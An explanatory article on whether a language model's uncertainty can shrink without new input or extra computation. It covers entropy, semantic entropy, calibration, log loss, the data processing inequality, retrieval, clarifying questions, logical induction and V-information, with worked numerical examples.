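# Can a language model's uncertainty shrink without new input or extra computation?

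## What does it mean for a model's answer to be uncertain?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The model computes the probabilities from its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developers set by training it on a great deal of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models of this kind, and the text a person types in is called the prompt. Lecture slides from Vassar (2025) describe the writing of a reply as a two-step loop in which the program computes the probability of each possible next token from the text so far, then samples one token from those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats both steps until it samples a token that marks the end.

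In the plainest sense, a model's answer is uncertain when the same prompt can produce different answers. This happens when the model picks its next words at random, according to the probabilities it assigns them. If it puts 90% on "Paris" after the words "The capital of France is", then about nine runs in ten continue with "Paris" and the rest continue with something else.

In June 2025 Michał Karpowicz wrote that uncertainty cannot disappear from a model's response unless the model receives new information or does computational work to draw out what was implicit. Whether that is true depends on what "uncertainty" means, and researchers use the word for several quantities that can change independently of one another.

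### Words and meanings

The usual measure of spread is entropy. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of −p × log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has 0.

One can compute entropy at every token a model writes, but it often reflects a choice between equally good words rather than doubt about a fact. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) gives an example of each. Suppose a model writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" with only 5% on "Finland". The low probability is a useful warning, since the lake is in Sweden. Now suppose it writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" with 5% on "lakes". This low probability doesn't indicate an error, because the other 95% went to "landscapes", "cities" and other words that would have worked as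 well.

The solution is to measure entropy over meanings instead of strings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three strings with the same meaning. If a model produced each a third of the time, the entropy over strings would be 1.58 bits and the entropy over meanings would be 0. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to a question, grouped two answers together when each implied the other, and computed the entropy over the groups. Across 30 combinations of model and task, this predicted wrong answers with a score of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy over strings. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Grouping takes judgement and can go wrong. For example,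 when asked when a broadcaster's digital service began, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method put these in different groups.

A model's answer distribution is the set of probabilities that it gives each distinct answer to a prompt, with answers that mean the same thing grouped together. These probabilities are calculated given only the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Suppose a model reasons before it answers, and its reasoning settles on heads in half the runs and tails in the other half. The final word is nearly certain in every run by the time the model reaches it, but the answer distribution still has an entropy of 1 bit.

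### Four quantities under one name

The spread of the answer distribution is different from the chance that the given answer is wrong, though the two often go together. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, it gave the correct protein variant in some runs and an incorrect one in others, so the spread was a sign of the problem. But a model that has absorbed a popular misconception will repeat it in every run, giving wrong answers with no spread. Answers can also vary without being wrong. If asked for an animal that lives in the desert, a model may name a dozen different species across runs, all of them correct.

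Uncertainty can also refer to expressed confidence, which is how sure the reply sounds, whether through words like "probably" or a stated percentage. A reader usually has only this to judge by, but Ahdritz and colleagues observe that language models tend to phrase falsehoods as confidently as truths.

The last quantity is the uncertainty an ideal reasoner would still have after drawing, without error, every consequence of the available evidence, which is the prompt and everything stored in the weights. In the mathematics of prediction, this is the conditional entropy H(Y | X), the uncertainty about an outcome Y that remains for the best possible predictor with access to X.

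Whether Karpowicz's claim is true depends on which of these meanings of uncertainty is used. It is plainly false for expressed confidence, since a user can ask for a firm reply and get one. It is also false for spread, because if the program always takes the most probable token instead of sampling, every run gives the same answer even though nobody has learned anything.

Even a model's chance of error can fall without new input or extra computation. Suppose a question has two possible one-word answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, which are also the true odds. Sampling from these probabilities produces a wrong answer 48% of the time, while always choosing the more likely answer reduces that to 40%, the lowest error rate possible in this example.

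The claim that uncertainty shrinks only with new input or extra computation is true for an ideal reasoner, but the part about computation is irrelevant because an ideal reasoner has already done all of it. New information reduces uncertainty on average, though a single surprising observation can increase it. To be both true and useful, the claim must be about a reasoner with limits, and it must distinguish justified reductions in uncertainty from unjustified ones.

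### A coin, a number, a birthday and a capital

Four small questions make the difference concrete.

If someone tosses a fair coin and puts a cup over it, even an ideal reasoner has 1 bit of uncertainty about which side is up until somebody lifts the cup. Answering the question requires new input, meaning anything that depends on the world and was in neither the prompt nor the weights, such as a retrieved page, an instrument's reading, or a user's reply.

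The ideal reasoner has no uncertainty about whether 8,051 is prime, because it equals 83 × 97. A person in a hurry, going only by the number's size and its final digit of 1, would put the chance that it is prime at about 28%. Dividing by the primes in order finds a factor on the twenty-third try, and someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can factor it in one line. Both methods answer the question without any new fact about the world. For a language model, the answer is implicit information, which means that it follows from the prompt and the weights but the model has not yet worked it out or recalled it. Computational uncertainty is doubt about something that one's own information already determines, and it remains only because the work hasn't been done.

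A model may be unsure of an obscure person's birthday even though the date appeared in the training text and left a trace in the weights. In that case, the model may be able to recall it. If the date never appeared, no amount of reasoning will produce it, and the model needs to look it up. With every day of the year equally likely, the uncertainty is about 8.5 bits. Someone who sees only that the model is unsure can't easily tell which case applies.

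The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi if the asker means the country and Atlanta if they mean the American state. A model may know both facts perfectly and still be uncertain which answer to give, because it doesn't know which Georgia the asker means. Removing that uncertainty takes either new input from the asker or a longer answer that gives both capitals and says which Georgia each belongs to.

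### Ignorance, chance and ambiguity

The research literature usually divides uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more data or a better model would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, or from a question having several right answers, and improving the model doesn't remove it.

The birthday is a clear case of ignorance. The other three questions fit less well. The coin has already landed, so looking at it would settle the question, though most people would call a coin toss chance. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) makes the general point that what counts as irreducible depends on what the predictor can observe. The doubt about 8,051 is a kind of ignorance that doesn't come from a lack of data, so defining ignorance as missing data leaves out what the second half of Karpowicz's claim is about. The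 doubt about Georgia comes from the wording of the question.

Ambiguity is a serious difficulty in measuring what a model doesn't know. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) studied questions that have several right answers however carefully they are worded. For example, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers to a question asking for an essential component of the fire triangle. They excluded questions of the Georgia type, because a clarification resolves them. For about 3,000 questions, they estimated the true distribution over right answers by counting how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. They then tested whether standard uncertainty estimates could rank the questions by how far a model's distribution was from the true one.

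The estimates worked on ordinary trivia questions with a single right answer. Entropy over meanings scored between 0.73 and 0.91 for the six models tested, where guessing would score 0.5. On the two sets of questions with several right answers, it scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on one and between 0.57 and 0.67 on the other. Methods that compare several models or read a model's internal activity also did poorly.

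Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over three answers. It is close to perfect if the question is about the fire triangle, where all three are right, but it is guessing if the question has only one right answer. The distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the distribution can tell them apart. Tomov and colleagues prove this without relying on their data. Their exact scores do depend on the data, and the Wikipedia counts are a stand-in. The researchers concede that nobody has shown that a model with unlimited training data would converge on such frequencies.

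In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) returned to the Georgia type of uncertainty. They wrote 539 questions in three versions each, one with a single right answer, one with several, and one with a crucial detail removed, and tested three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on them. When the detail was missing, the models overwhelmingly chose one reading and answered it with apparent confidence, and seldom asked what the user meant. So a model's answers can vary little even when the question has several possible readings. Goloburda and colleagues caution that commercial systems, which often have clarification built in, may behave differently.

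Entropy alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether a model has resolved anything. We also need a number that depends on the actual outcome.

### Checking entropy against loss

That number is log loss, the penalty −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. The penalty is 0.15 bits for a forecaster who gave the correct answer a probability of 90%, 3.32 bits for one who gave it 10%, and infinite for one who ruled it out.

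Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a spam filter is well calibrated, about 70% of the emails it marks as 70% likely to be spam are spam. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of rain forecasts from 1920. The forecaster gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain on fifteen occasions, and it rained on eight of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. Calibration applies only to a long run of forecasts, not to a single one.

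When a question has more than two possible answers, calibration can be defined in a weak or a strong sense. The weak version checks only the probability given to the most likely answer. The strong version checks the full distribution. For example, when a forecaster gives three species of iris probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%, the flowers in such cases should turn out to be those species 70%, 10% and 20% of the time. Silva Filho and colleagues complain that authors often use the weak version without noticing how much weaker it is. The discussion below requires the strong version.

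When a fully calibrated forecaster gives a 70/30 forecast, the favoured outcome occurs 70% of the time, with a log loss of 0.51 bits, and the other outcome occurs 30% of the time, with a log loss of 1.74 bits. The average loss is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74, or 0.88 bits. This sum is also the formula for the entropy of a 70/30 split. The same holds for every other distribution the forecaster might issue, so average log loss equals average entropy for a forecaster calibrated over the full distribution. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove the general result, in which miscalibration adds a non-negative term to the loss.

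If the forecaster starts saying 95/5 on the same questions but is still right 70% of the time, entropy drops from 0.88 bits to 0.29. Log loss rises from 0.88 bits to 1.35, because each miss now has a loss of 4.32 bits. The forecasts look more certain but are less useful. If the forecaster had first done some work and become right 95% of the time, both entropy and log loss would have fallen to 0.29 bits.

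When a model becomes less uncertain, its entropy falls. We can test whether that drop is justified by checking whether its log loss falls by a matching amount.

An underconfident forecaster who gives 60/40 forecasts but is right 90% of the time can reduce both the uncertainty of those forecasts and their average error by stating 90% instead. But to know whether to raise their confidence, and by how much, they need a record of past forecasts and outcomes, which is information about the world.

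When a question has several right answers, the loss also has a minimum above zero. If heat, fuel and oxygen each count as the true answer about a third of the time, even a perfect model has an average loss of about 1.58 bits. A model that always answers "oxygen" has zero entropy but infinite loss. By this measure its certainty is a fault, although the answer would satisfy a user who wanted any one component.

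Calibration also doesn't guarantee knowledge. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe an event that has a 90% chance of happening under one observable condition and 10% under another, where the two conditions are equally common. A forecaster who ignores the condition and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and their entropy and average loss are both 1 bit. A forecaster who uses the condition is also calibrated, but their entropy and average loss are both 0.47 bits.

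*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the comparison of entropy with log loss to language models, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) applied it to models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Both papers score whole passages of text. Scoring answers by meaning is easier to interpret, but with only ten samples, a true answer that doesn't appear gets an estimated probability of 0 and an infinite loss, so one needs to take more samples or reserve some probability for unseen answers.

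Cao and colleagues also point out that equality between average entropy and average loss is a weaker condition than calibration. Errors can cancel. Suppose that on half of a set of yes-or-no questions a forecaster says 90% and is right 80% of the time, and on the other half says 80% and is right 96% of the time. The forecaster is miscalibrated on both halves, yet average entropy and average loss are both about 0.6 bits. Grouping the questions by entropy reveals the miscalibration, since where the forecaster says 90%, the entropy is 0.47 bits and the loss is 0.79.

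## Can a model learn about the world from its own text?

When a model reasons before it answers, it first writes intermediate text, known as a chain of thought. The program feeds this text back in along with the prompt, so the final answer depends on more text than the user supplied. The extra text adds no evidence about the world beyond what the prompt and the weights already contain. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory.

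### Mutual information

The theorem relies on a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Let Z be the fact in question and C a piece of text. H(Z) is the entropy of Z before anyone reads the text, and H(Z | C) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

I(Z; C) = H(Z) − H(Z | C)

Suppose Z is the side a fair coin landed on. If C is a truthful report from someone who looked, learning C reduces the entropy of Z from 1 bit to 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the person instead tossed a second coin to decide what to report, the mutual information is 0. Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas prove in their standard textbook, *Elements of Information Theory* (1991), that mutual information is never negative and that it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

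A second version of the measure gives the information about Z that the text C adds for a reader who already has X: I(Z; C | X) = H(Z | X) − H(Z | X, C).

### The proof

Let X be everything the model has, meaning the prompt and the weights, and let C be the text it writes. The program computes the probabilities for each token from X and the tokens already written, then uses a random number to pick one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text, p(c | x). The fact Z appears nowhere in this calculation except through X. Given X, then, the text is equally likely whatever the truth about Z:

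p(c | x, z) = p(c | x)

Bayes' rule gives the belief that an ideal reasoner should hold after reading the text:

p(z | x, c) = p(z | x) × p(c | x, z) / p(c | x)

The last two factors cancel, leaving p(z | x), the belief the reasoner started with. No possible text changes this belief, so H(Z | X, C) = H(Z | X) and I(Z; C | X) = 0.

The textbook proves a more general inequality for any chain Z → X → C, in which Z affects C only through X. The proof expands the information that X and C jointly carry about Z in two ways:

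I(Z; X) + I(Z; C | X) = I(Z; C) + I(Z; X | C)

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so I(Z; C) is at most I(Z; X). A text can't add information about Z to what was in the prompt and the weights, though it can lose some, as a bad summary does.

The model rereads its text as it goes, but this makes no difference. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024) note in *Prompting the Unknown* that feeding the growing text back in changes the input at each step without adding a new source of randomness.

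Suppose a user tells a model that a fair coin lies under a cup. The model writes ten thousand words about the physics of coin tosses and concludes "heads", as it does in 80% of runs. In 40% of runs, the model concludes "heads" and the coin is heads, and in another 40%, it concludes "heads" and the coin is tails. So when the model concludes "heads", the coin is heads half the time, and the uncertainty is still 1 bit. If someone who had looked under the cup wrote the same text, a reader who knew they had looked would learn 1 bit from it.

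The proof requires the random numbers to be independent of the fact, since a program that used the coin itself to pick its tokens would reveal how the coin had landed. It also requires X to include the weights. People learn from what models write because they don't have the weights. If a model recalls an obscure person's birthday from its training, a user may gain as much as 8.5 bits. An ideal reasoner with the weights gains nothing, because it could already work out the date.

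### A student's wrong answer

*Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) applies this result to chains of thought about a student's misconception. Suppose a student writes that (−2)² = −4, and a tutor wants to know why. The student may have read (−2)² as −(2²), multiplied −2 by 2 instead of squaring it, or known the rule and made a slip.

Here Z is the cause of the mistake. Xu and Yu prove that if a fixed model sees only the exercise and the answer, its chain of thought carries no further information about Z. Suppose each of two misconceptions has a probability of 40% and a slip has a probability of 20%. However long the model reasons, the entropy stays at 1.52 bits and even the best diagnosis is wrong 60% of the time.

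A second answer from the student would help. If the tutor asks for (−3)², the first misconception leads to −9, the second to −6, and a student who knows the rule should write 9. Assuming students follow their rules without further slips, the reply removes all 1.52 bits of uncertainty. Asking for (−2)³ would be less useful. The first misconception gives −8, which is also the correct answer, so the tutor couldn't tell that misconception from a slip. The reply would remove 0.97 bits on average.

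Xu and Yu caution that their bound doesn't show that chains of thought make models overconfident, or that longer reasoning worsens calibration. They leave those questions to experiments and report no results on them, because they withdrew their performance tables after an audit showed that the script had filled in fixed numbers instead of calculating them. The proof doesn't depend on those tables.

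### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem describes an ideal reasoner, who knows whether 8,051 is prime before the model writes anything. It is of little use to a limited reasoner, who may need to write out the divisions to find the answer.

The theorem also doesn't restrict the probabilities that a real model outputs. After generating ten thousand words about the coin, a model may output a 95% probability of heads. If it does this with many coins, its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.29, but its average log loss rises from 1 bit to 2.20. The theorem implies that the extra confidence is unjustified.

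### What a report from outside does

New input differs from a model's own text, but it doesn't always make a reasoner more certain. Suppose a model gives a well-calibrated probability of 90% that a museum opens on Mondays. The entropy is 0.469 bits. The model then checks a listings website that is right 80% of the time, whether the museum is open or closed.

The website lists the museum as open either when the museum is open and the website is right (probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or when the museum is closed and the website is wrong (probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). An "open" listing therefore has a probability of 0.74, and the museum is open in 0.72/0.74, or 97%, of those cases. The same calculation for a "closed" listing gives the second row of the table.

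| Website's listing | How often | Belief that the museum is open | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 74% | 97.3% | 0.179 bits |
| Closed | 26% | 69.2% | 0.890 bits |
| Weighted average | | 90% | 0.364 bits |

A contrary report nearly doubles the entropy, but the model should still take it into account. Lowering its probability from 90% to 69% gives an average log loss of 0.89 bits in those cases, compared with 1.13 bits if it kept its probability at 90%.

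Averaged over both kinds of report, the entropy falls from 0.469 bits to 0.364. The difference of 0.105 bits is the mutual information between the website's listing and the museum's actual hours. The average can never rise, because H(Z) − H(Z | C) is the mutual information, which is never negative. Cover and Thomas stress that this holds only on average, and that new evidence in a court case, for example, may increase the uncertainty. In their numerical example, the entropy starts at 0.544 bits. One possible observation removes all of it and the other raises it to 1 bit, but the average afterwards is 0.25 bits.

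### Why the expected belief doesn't move

The last row of the table also shows that the average belief after checking the website is 90%, the same as before. This is true of any evidence. If H is a claim and E is a possible observation, then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the present belief, and the right side is the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. An ideal reasoner's beliefs form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value.

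*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, gives the property that name and lists other names for it, including the law of iterated expectations. According to the page, a small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. In the museum example, the belief has a 74% chance of rising by 7.3 percentage points and a 26% chance of falling by 20.8, so the expected change is zero.

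This is consistent with evidence leading people towards the truth on average. If the museum is open, the model's average belief that it is open rises to 91.7% after checking, and if it is closed, the average falls to 74.8%. Both are closer to the truth than the original 90%. But the model doesn't know which case it is in, and weighting the two averages by 90% and 10% gives 90% again.

So a reasoner can expect to become more certain, but not of any particular answer. If a model's confidence in its first answer predictably rises as it writes, either the earlier confidence was too low or the later confidence is too high. Researchers can test real models for this pattern.

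### Retrieved pages and tools

A tool can give a model new input, such as a thermometer reading, or just do computation for it. When a model uses a calculator to factor 8,051, the result follows from the prompt and adds no information about the world.

Retrieval means searching the web or a collection of documents and adding the results to the prompt. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, measured its effect on entropy and error. They gave a model a question and another model's answer, and asked it whether the answer was true or false. They computed the entropy of the verdict from the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". Then they added the top three web search results to the prompt and asked again.

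In one test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged answers to 2,000 questions from each of four standard question sets. Its accuracy rose on all four, most on PopQA (from 44% to 88%) and least on TriviaQA (from 71% to 84%). Average entropy fell on all four sets, but entropy rose for some questions. On PopQA, it fell for 85% of questions and rose for 14%. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, it fell for 70% and rose for 29%. Badshah and colleagues attribute the increases in entropy to search results that disagreed or were only partly relevant.

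Search results sometimes corrected a confident mistake. A larger judge model initially accepted the claim that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and described it as well documented. It rejected the claim after the search results named Johnny Depp instead.

Entropy and error fell together in these results, but we can't tell whether they fell by matching amounts, because the paper reports accuracy instead of log loss. The judge's initial probabilities were certainly too confident on PopQA, because a calibrated judge that chooses the more likely of two verdicts is right at least half the time, and this one was right only 44% of the time.

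Badshah and colleagues also tested whether a second look would work as well as a search by asking the judge, without new evidence, whether its own first verdict was correct. They measured what share of verdicts a system could accept while keeping the error rate among those accepted to 20%. On HotpotQA, the share was 5% with the first verdict alone, 7% with the second look, and 74% with search results. In the paper's table, the share was 57% when the researchers used the retrieval prompt but left the space for search results empty. This conflicts with the paper's text, which gives 7% or less for every method without retrieval. If the table is right, much of the gain on this set came from changing the prompt's wording.

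Retrieved text can also be misleading or irrelevant. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in retrieval systems, includes a method in which a model writes an imaginary document and then searches for real ones that resemble it. On a set of olympiad problems, retrieving more documents this way made performance much worse and raised uncertainty substantially, because the added documents were increasingly irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues found that responses varied more when they added meaningful text about an unrelated subject to a prompt. Their theoretical result, that more information in the prompt lowers the entropy of the response, applies to information relevant to the task.

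*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) examined questions that models answered correctly both with and without retrieved documents. Relevant documents significantly raised the models' confidence in seven of twelve combinations of model and question set. These results don't show whether the increase was justified, because they cover only correct answers. Testing that would also require measuring how confidence changes when the answers are wrong.

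### Clarifying questions

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia and is equally likely to mean the country or the state, asking which one they mean yields 1 bit. The model can calculate this expected information gain before it asks. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) defines it as the mutual information between the hidden target and the user's future answer.

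*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this quantity to choose questions. When each possibility determines whether the answer is yes or no, the expected gain equals the entropy of the answer. Suppose a patient has one of eight equally likely diseases, so the entropy is 3 bits. A question that separates four diseases from the other four gains 1 bit. A question about a symptom that only one disease causes gains 0.54 bits on average, although a "yes" would settle the diagnosis. The method has a model propose several questions, simulate possible answers a few steps ahead, and ask the question with the highest expected reward. It improved the success rate in medical diagnosis, troubleshooting and twenty questions by an average of 38.1% over prompting the model directly.

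More answers usually help, but lower entropy doesn't guarantee better results. *BALAR* (2026) tested a method that tracks its beliefs and asks a series of questions. On two of three benchmarks, accuracy rose steadily as the conversation went on. On the third, a set of detective cases, each question kept reducing entropy by about the same amount, but accuracy didn't rise as consistently.

It also matters who answers a clarifying question. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several models answer a vague request and computes the entropy over the meanings of their answers. It then adds a clarifying question and a simulated user's reply to the request, and measures how far the entropy falls. This method can create training data without human annotators and identify which questions would narrow the answers. But if a model invents the reply from the request alone, the data processing inequality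 also applies to that reply. The answers may agree more closely, but the reply contains no new information about what the actual user wanted.

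## How can computation reduce uncertainty when it adds no information?

An ideal reasoner already knows whether 8,051 is prime, but a limited one has to start with an estimate. About one in nine whole numbers near 8,051 is prime, since the density of primes near a number is roughly 1 divided by its natural logarithm. The final digit rules out 2 and 5 as factors, which multiplies the probability by 2.5, to the 28% mentioned earlier.

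Each failed division then raises the chance that 8,051 is prime. A third of the remaining candidates are multiples of 3, so learning that 3 doesn't divide 8,051 multiplies the chance by 3/2. Ruling out 7 multiplies it by 7/6. Between 7,000 and 9,000 there are 217 primes, and only eight composite numbers with no prime factor below 83, so someone who has ruled out every prime up to 79 should be about 96% sure that 8,051 is prime. Dividing by 83 then shows that it is composite, since 8,051 is 83 × 97.

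| Work done so far | Chance that 8,051 is prime | Entropy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and last digit only | 28% | 0.85 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 3 fails | 42% | 0.98 bits | 0.78 bits |
| 7 fails | 49% | 1.00 bits | 0.96 bits |
| Every prime up to 79 fails | 96% | 0.22 bits | 4.81 bits |
| 83 succeeds | 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Entropy and log loss should be compared on average, so the low entropy and very high log loss just before the end don't show that the reduction was unjustified. If the same person tests all 225 numbers in this range that survive the same divisions, and says 96.4% each time, they will be right for 217 and wrong for eight. Their average log loss will be 0.22 bits, the same as their entropy. The reasoning was sound, and 8,051 is one of the eight exceptions. Like a report from outside, a computation reduces a well-calibrated reasoner's uncertainty on average, though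 a single step can increase it or make the wrong answer seem more likely.

Computational uncertainty depends on the reasoner's method and budget as well as on the question. Someone who spots that 8,051 is 90² − 7² gets the factors 90 − 7 and 90 + 7 at once, without going through the 96% stage.

### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory doesn't allow anyone to say 28%, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a reasoner who obeys the rule must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. This assumes that a rational person already knows every logical consequence of what they know, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience.

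Ian Hacking objected to this rule in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted online in 2012). To comply fully with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π must compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking proposed applying the rule only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Under the relaxed rule, 28% is a permissible belief about 8,051 until somebody finds the factor. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this doesn't determine which probability to assign in the meantime. The relaxed rule would also permit a reasoner to start at 99%.

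The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and later used the name "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought alone. In chess, for example, the whole position is visible on the board, but a player's estimate of whether a sacrifice wins will change as they work through the replies.

### Surface and depth information

The same problem arises in theories of information. A common definition measures the information in a statement by how many possibilities it excludes, or in bits by −log₂ of its probability. A mathematical truth excludes no possibilities and has a probability of 1, so it contains 0 bits. By this measure, proofs are never informative. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" and imagined a clever freshman asking, "in what other sense, then, does deductive reasoning give us new information?"

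D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) review the traditional answers in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*. Carl Hempel held that a theorem can be psychologically new to us without adding anything to the axioms. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that in a good enough notation we could see by inspection what follows from what. A truth table is such a notation for simple logic, because it lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements. But a table for fifty basic statements needs 2⁵⁰ rows, or about a thousand trillion. For logic that also includes "all" and "some", no procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows.

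Hintikka answered by distinguishing surface information from depth information. The abstract *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* (2005) bases the distinction on merely apparent possibilities, which look open until a logical inference rules them out. These count as possibilities for surface information but not for depth information, so deduction can increase only surface information. Hintikka proposed measuring surface information by how difficult it is to eliminate the merely apparent possibilities. In these terms, the primality of 8,051 is a merely apparent possibility that can be eliminated with either 23 divisions or one good idea.

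Hintikka developed the technical version for logic with quantifiers ("all" and "some"), and D'Agostino and Floridi object that it covers only a restricted set of deductions in that logic. It also makes every truth-table inference uninformative, including the one with a thousand trillion rows. They propose counting how often a proof has to suppose something that the premises don't contain. If the premises are that a key is in the drawer or the coat, and that it isn't in the drawer, one can conclude that it is in the coat without supposing anything. But if the premises are that the key is in one of the two places, and that the house is locked in either case, one has to suppose that the key is in the drawer, derive that the house is locked, and then do the same for the coat. D'Agostino and Floridi call the supposed facts "virtual information". Each limit on how deeply a reasoner may nest such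 suppositions defines a logic that a computer can handle in reasonable time, and these logics approach full propositional logic as the limit rises.

This gives a clear sense in which thinking is informative. It doesn't say how confident somebody should be when they are partway through.

### Beliefs that improve with thinking time

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied that problem by imagining a reasoner who watches a slow process prove theorems one after another. Each day, the reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including many that the process hasn't reached yet.

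"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 28% is a price of 28 cents. The reasoner must buy and sell at the posted prices. Suppose the reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader can buy one share a day, and once the proof appears, every share is worth $1. A trader exploits the market when their possible losses are limited but their profits grow without end, as they do here.

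A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. A trader is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this condition. The program lists all efficient traders, combines them into one large trader that gives less weight to those later in the list, and searches each day for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

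Several guarantees follow from this condition. The price of every statement eventually settles. If it kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high prices in good time, however hard each one is to prove. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7. The reasoner also becomes well calibrated, and its current price for a statement comes to match the price it expects the statement to have later. It therefore can't expect more thinking to move a belief in a known direction, just as it can't expect new evidence to do so.

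*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes such a reasoner as outpacing the deductive process. The 28% for 8,051 is a small example of this, since it can be reached from a statistical pattern among primes before anyone has done the division.

These results guarantee nothing about a particular day, because they hold either in the limit or with what Garrabrant and colleagues call "poor convergence bounds". They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. A logical inductor could therefore assign certainty to the false claim that 8,051 is prime every day for a million years, provided its prices were good enough after that. The program is also far too slow to use, and it has no way to choose which questions to work on.

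More computing time can't remove all uncertainty. If the axioms can neither prove nor disprove a statement, the probability the reasoner assigns to it settles strictly between 0 and 1.

### Information a limited predictor can use

Information theory can take limits into account more directly, by asking how well a predictor of a given kind could do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced a measure called V-information. V is a set of allowed predictors, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a certain size. The V-entropy of an outcome Y, given an input X, is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach:

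H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over predictors f in V, of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X)

The V-information is the improvement that the input allows:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the lowest loss that these predictors can reach with a blank input. If V includes every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a page records two fair coin tosses, and Y is whether they match. Let V contain only predictors that read the first symbol on the page and give a probability for Y. One toss carries no information about whether the two match, so their best prediction is 50%. The V-entropy is 1 bit and the V-information is 0. Now somebody reads the page and writes "same" or "different" at the top. The first symbol now determines Y, so the V-entropy falls to 0 and the V-information rises to 1 bit. The added word makes no difference to a predictor that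 can read the whole page.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues write that computation can "create usable information", for example by decrypting an intercepted message, and describe this as invalidating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, says that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use, so it doesn't violate the inequality. The second description is better because the inequality is about mutual information, while V-information is a different quantity that processing can raise. As *Conditional probing* (2021) notes, this difference between the two quantities disappears when V contains all functions, since two representations are then equally useful if each can be recovered from the other.

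This explains how a chain of thought can help without adding evidence. The average log loss of any predictor is at least the ordinary conditional entropy H(Y | X). Computation can bring a limited predictor's loss closer to this minimum but never below it, while new input can lower the minimum itself. The minimum is 0 for the primality of 8,051 and 1 bit for the coin under the cup, so a predictor that already assigns heads a 50% probability can't reduce its average loss by thinking longer.

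The size of the gain depends on the choice of V. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), a study of whether text helps to forecast time series, uses linear predictors and squared error. V-information then becomes R², the share of the variation that a regression explains. A low R² means a linear model can't exploit the text, but a stronger model might. V-entropy also describes only the best predictor in V. A particular language model may have a much higher loss than others of the same size, so one still has to measure its loss.

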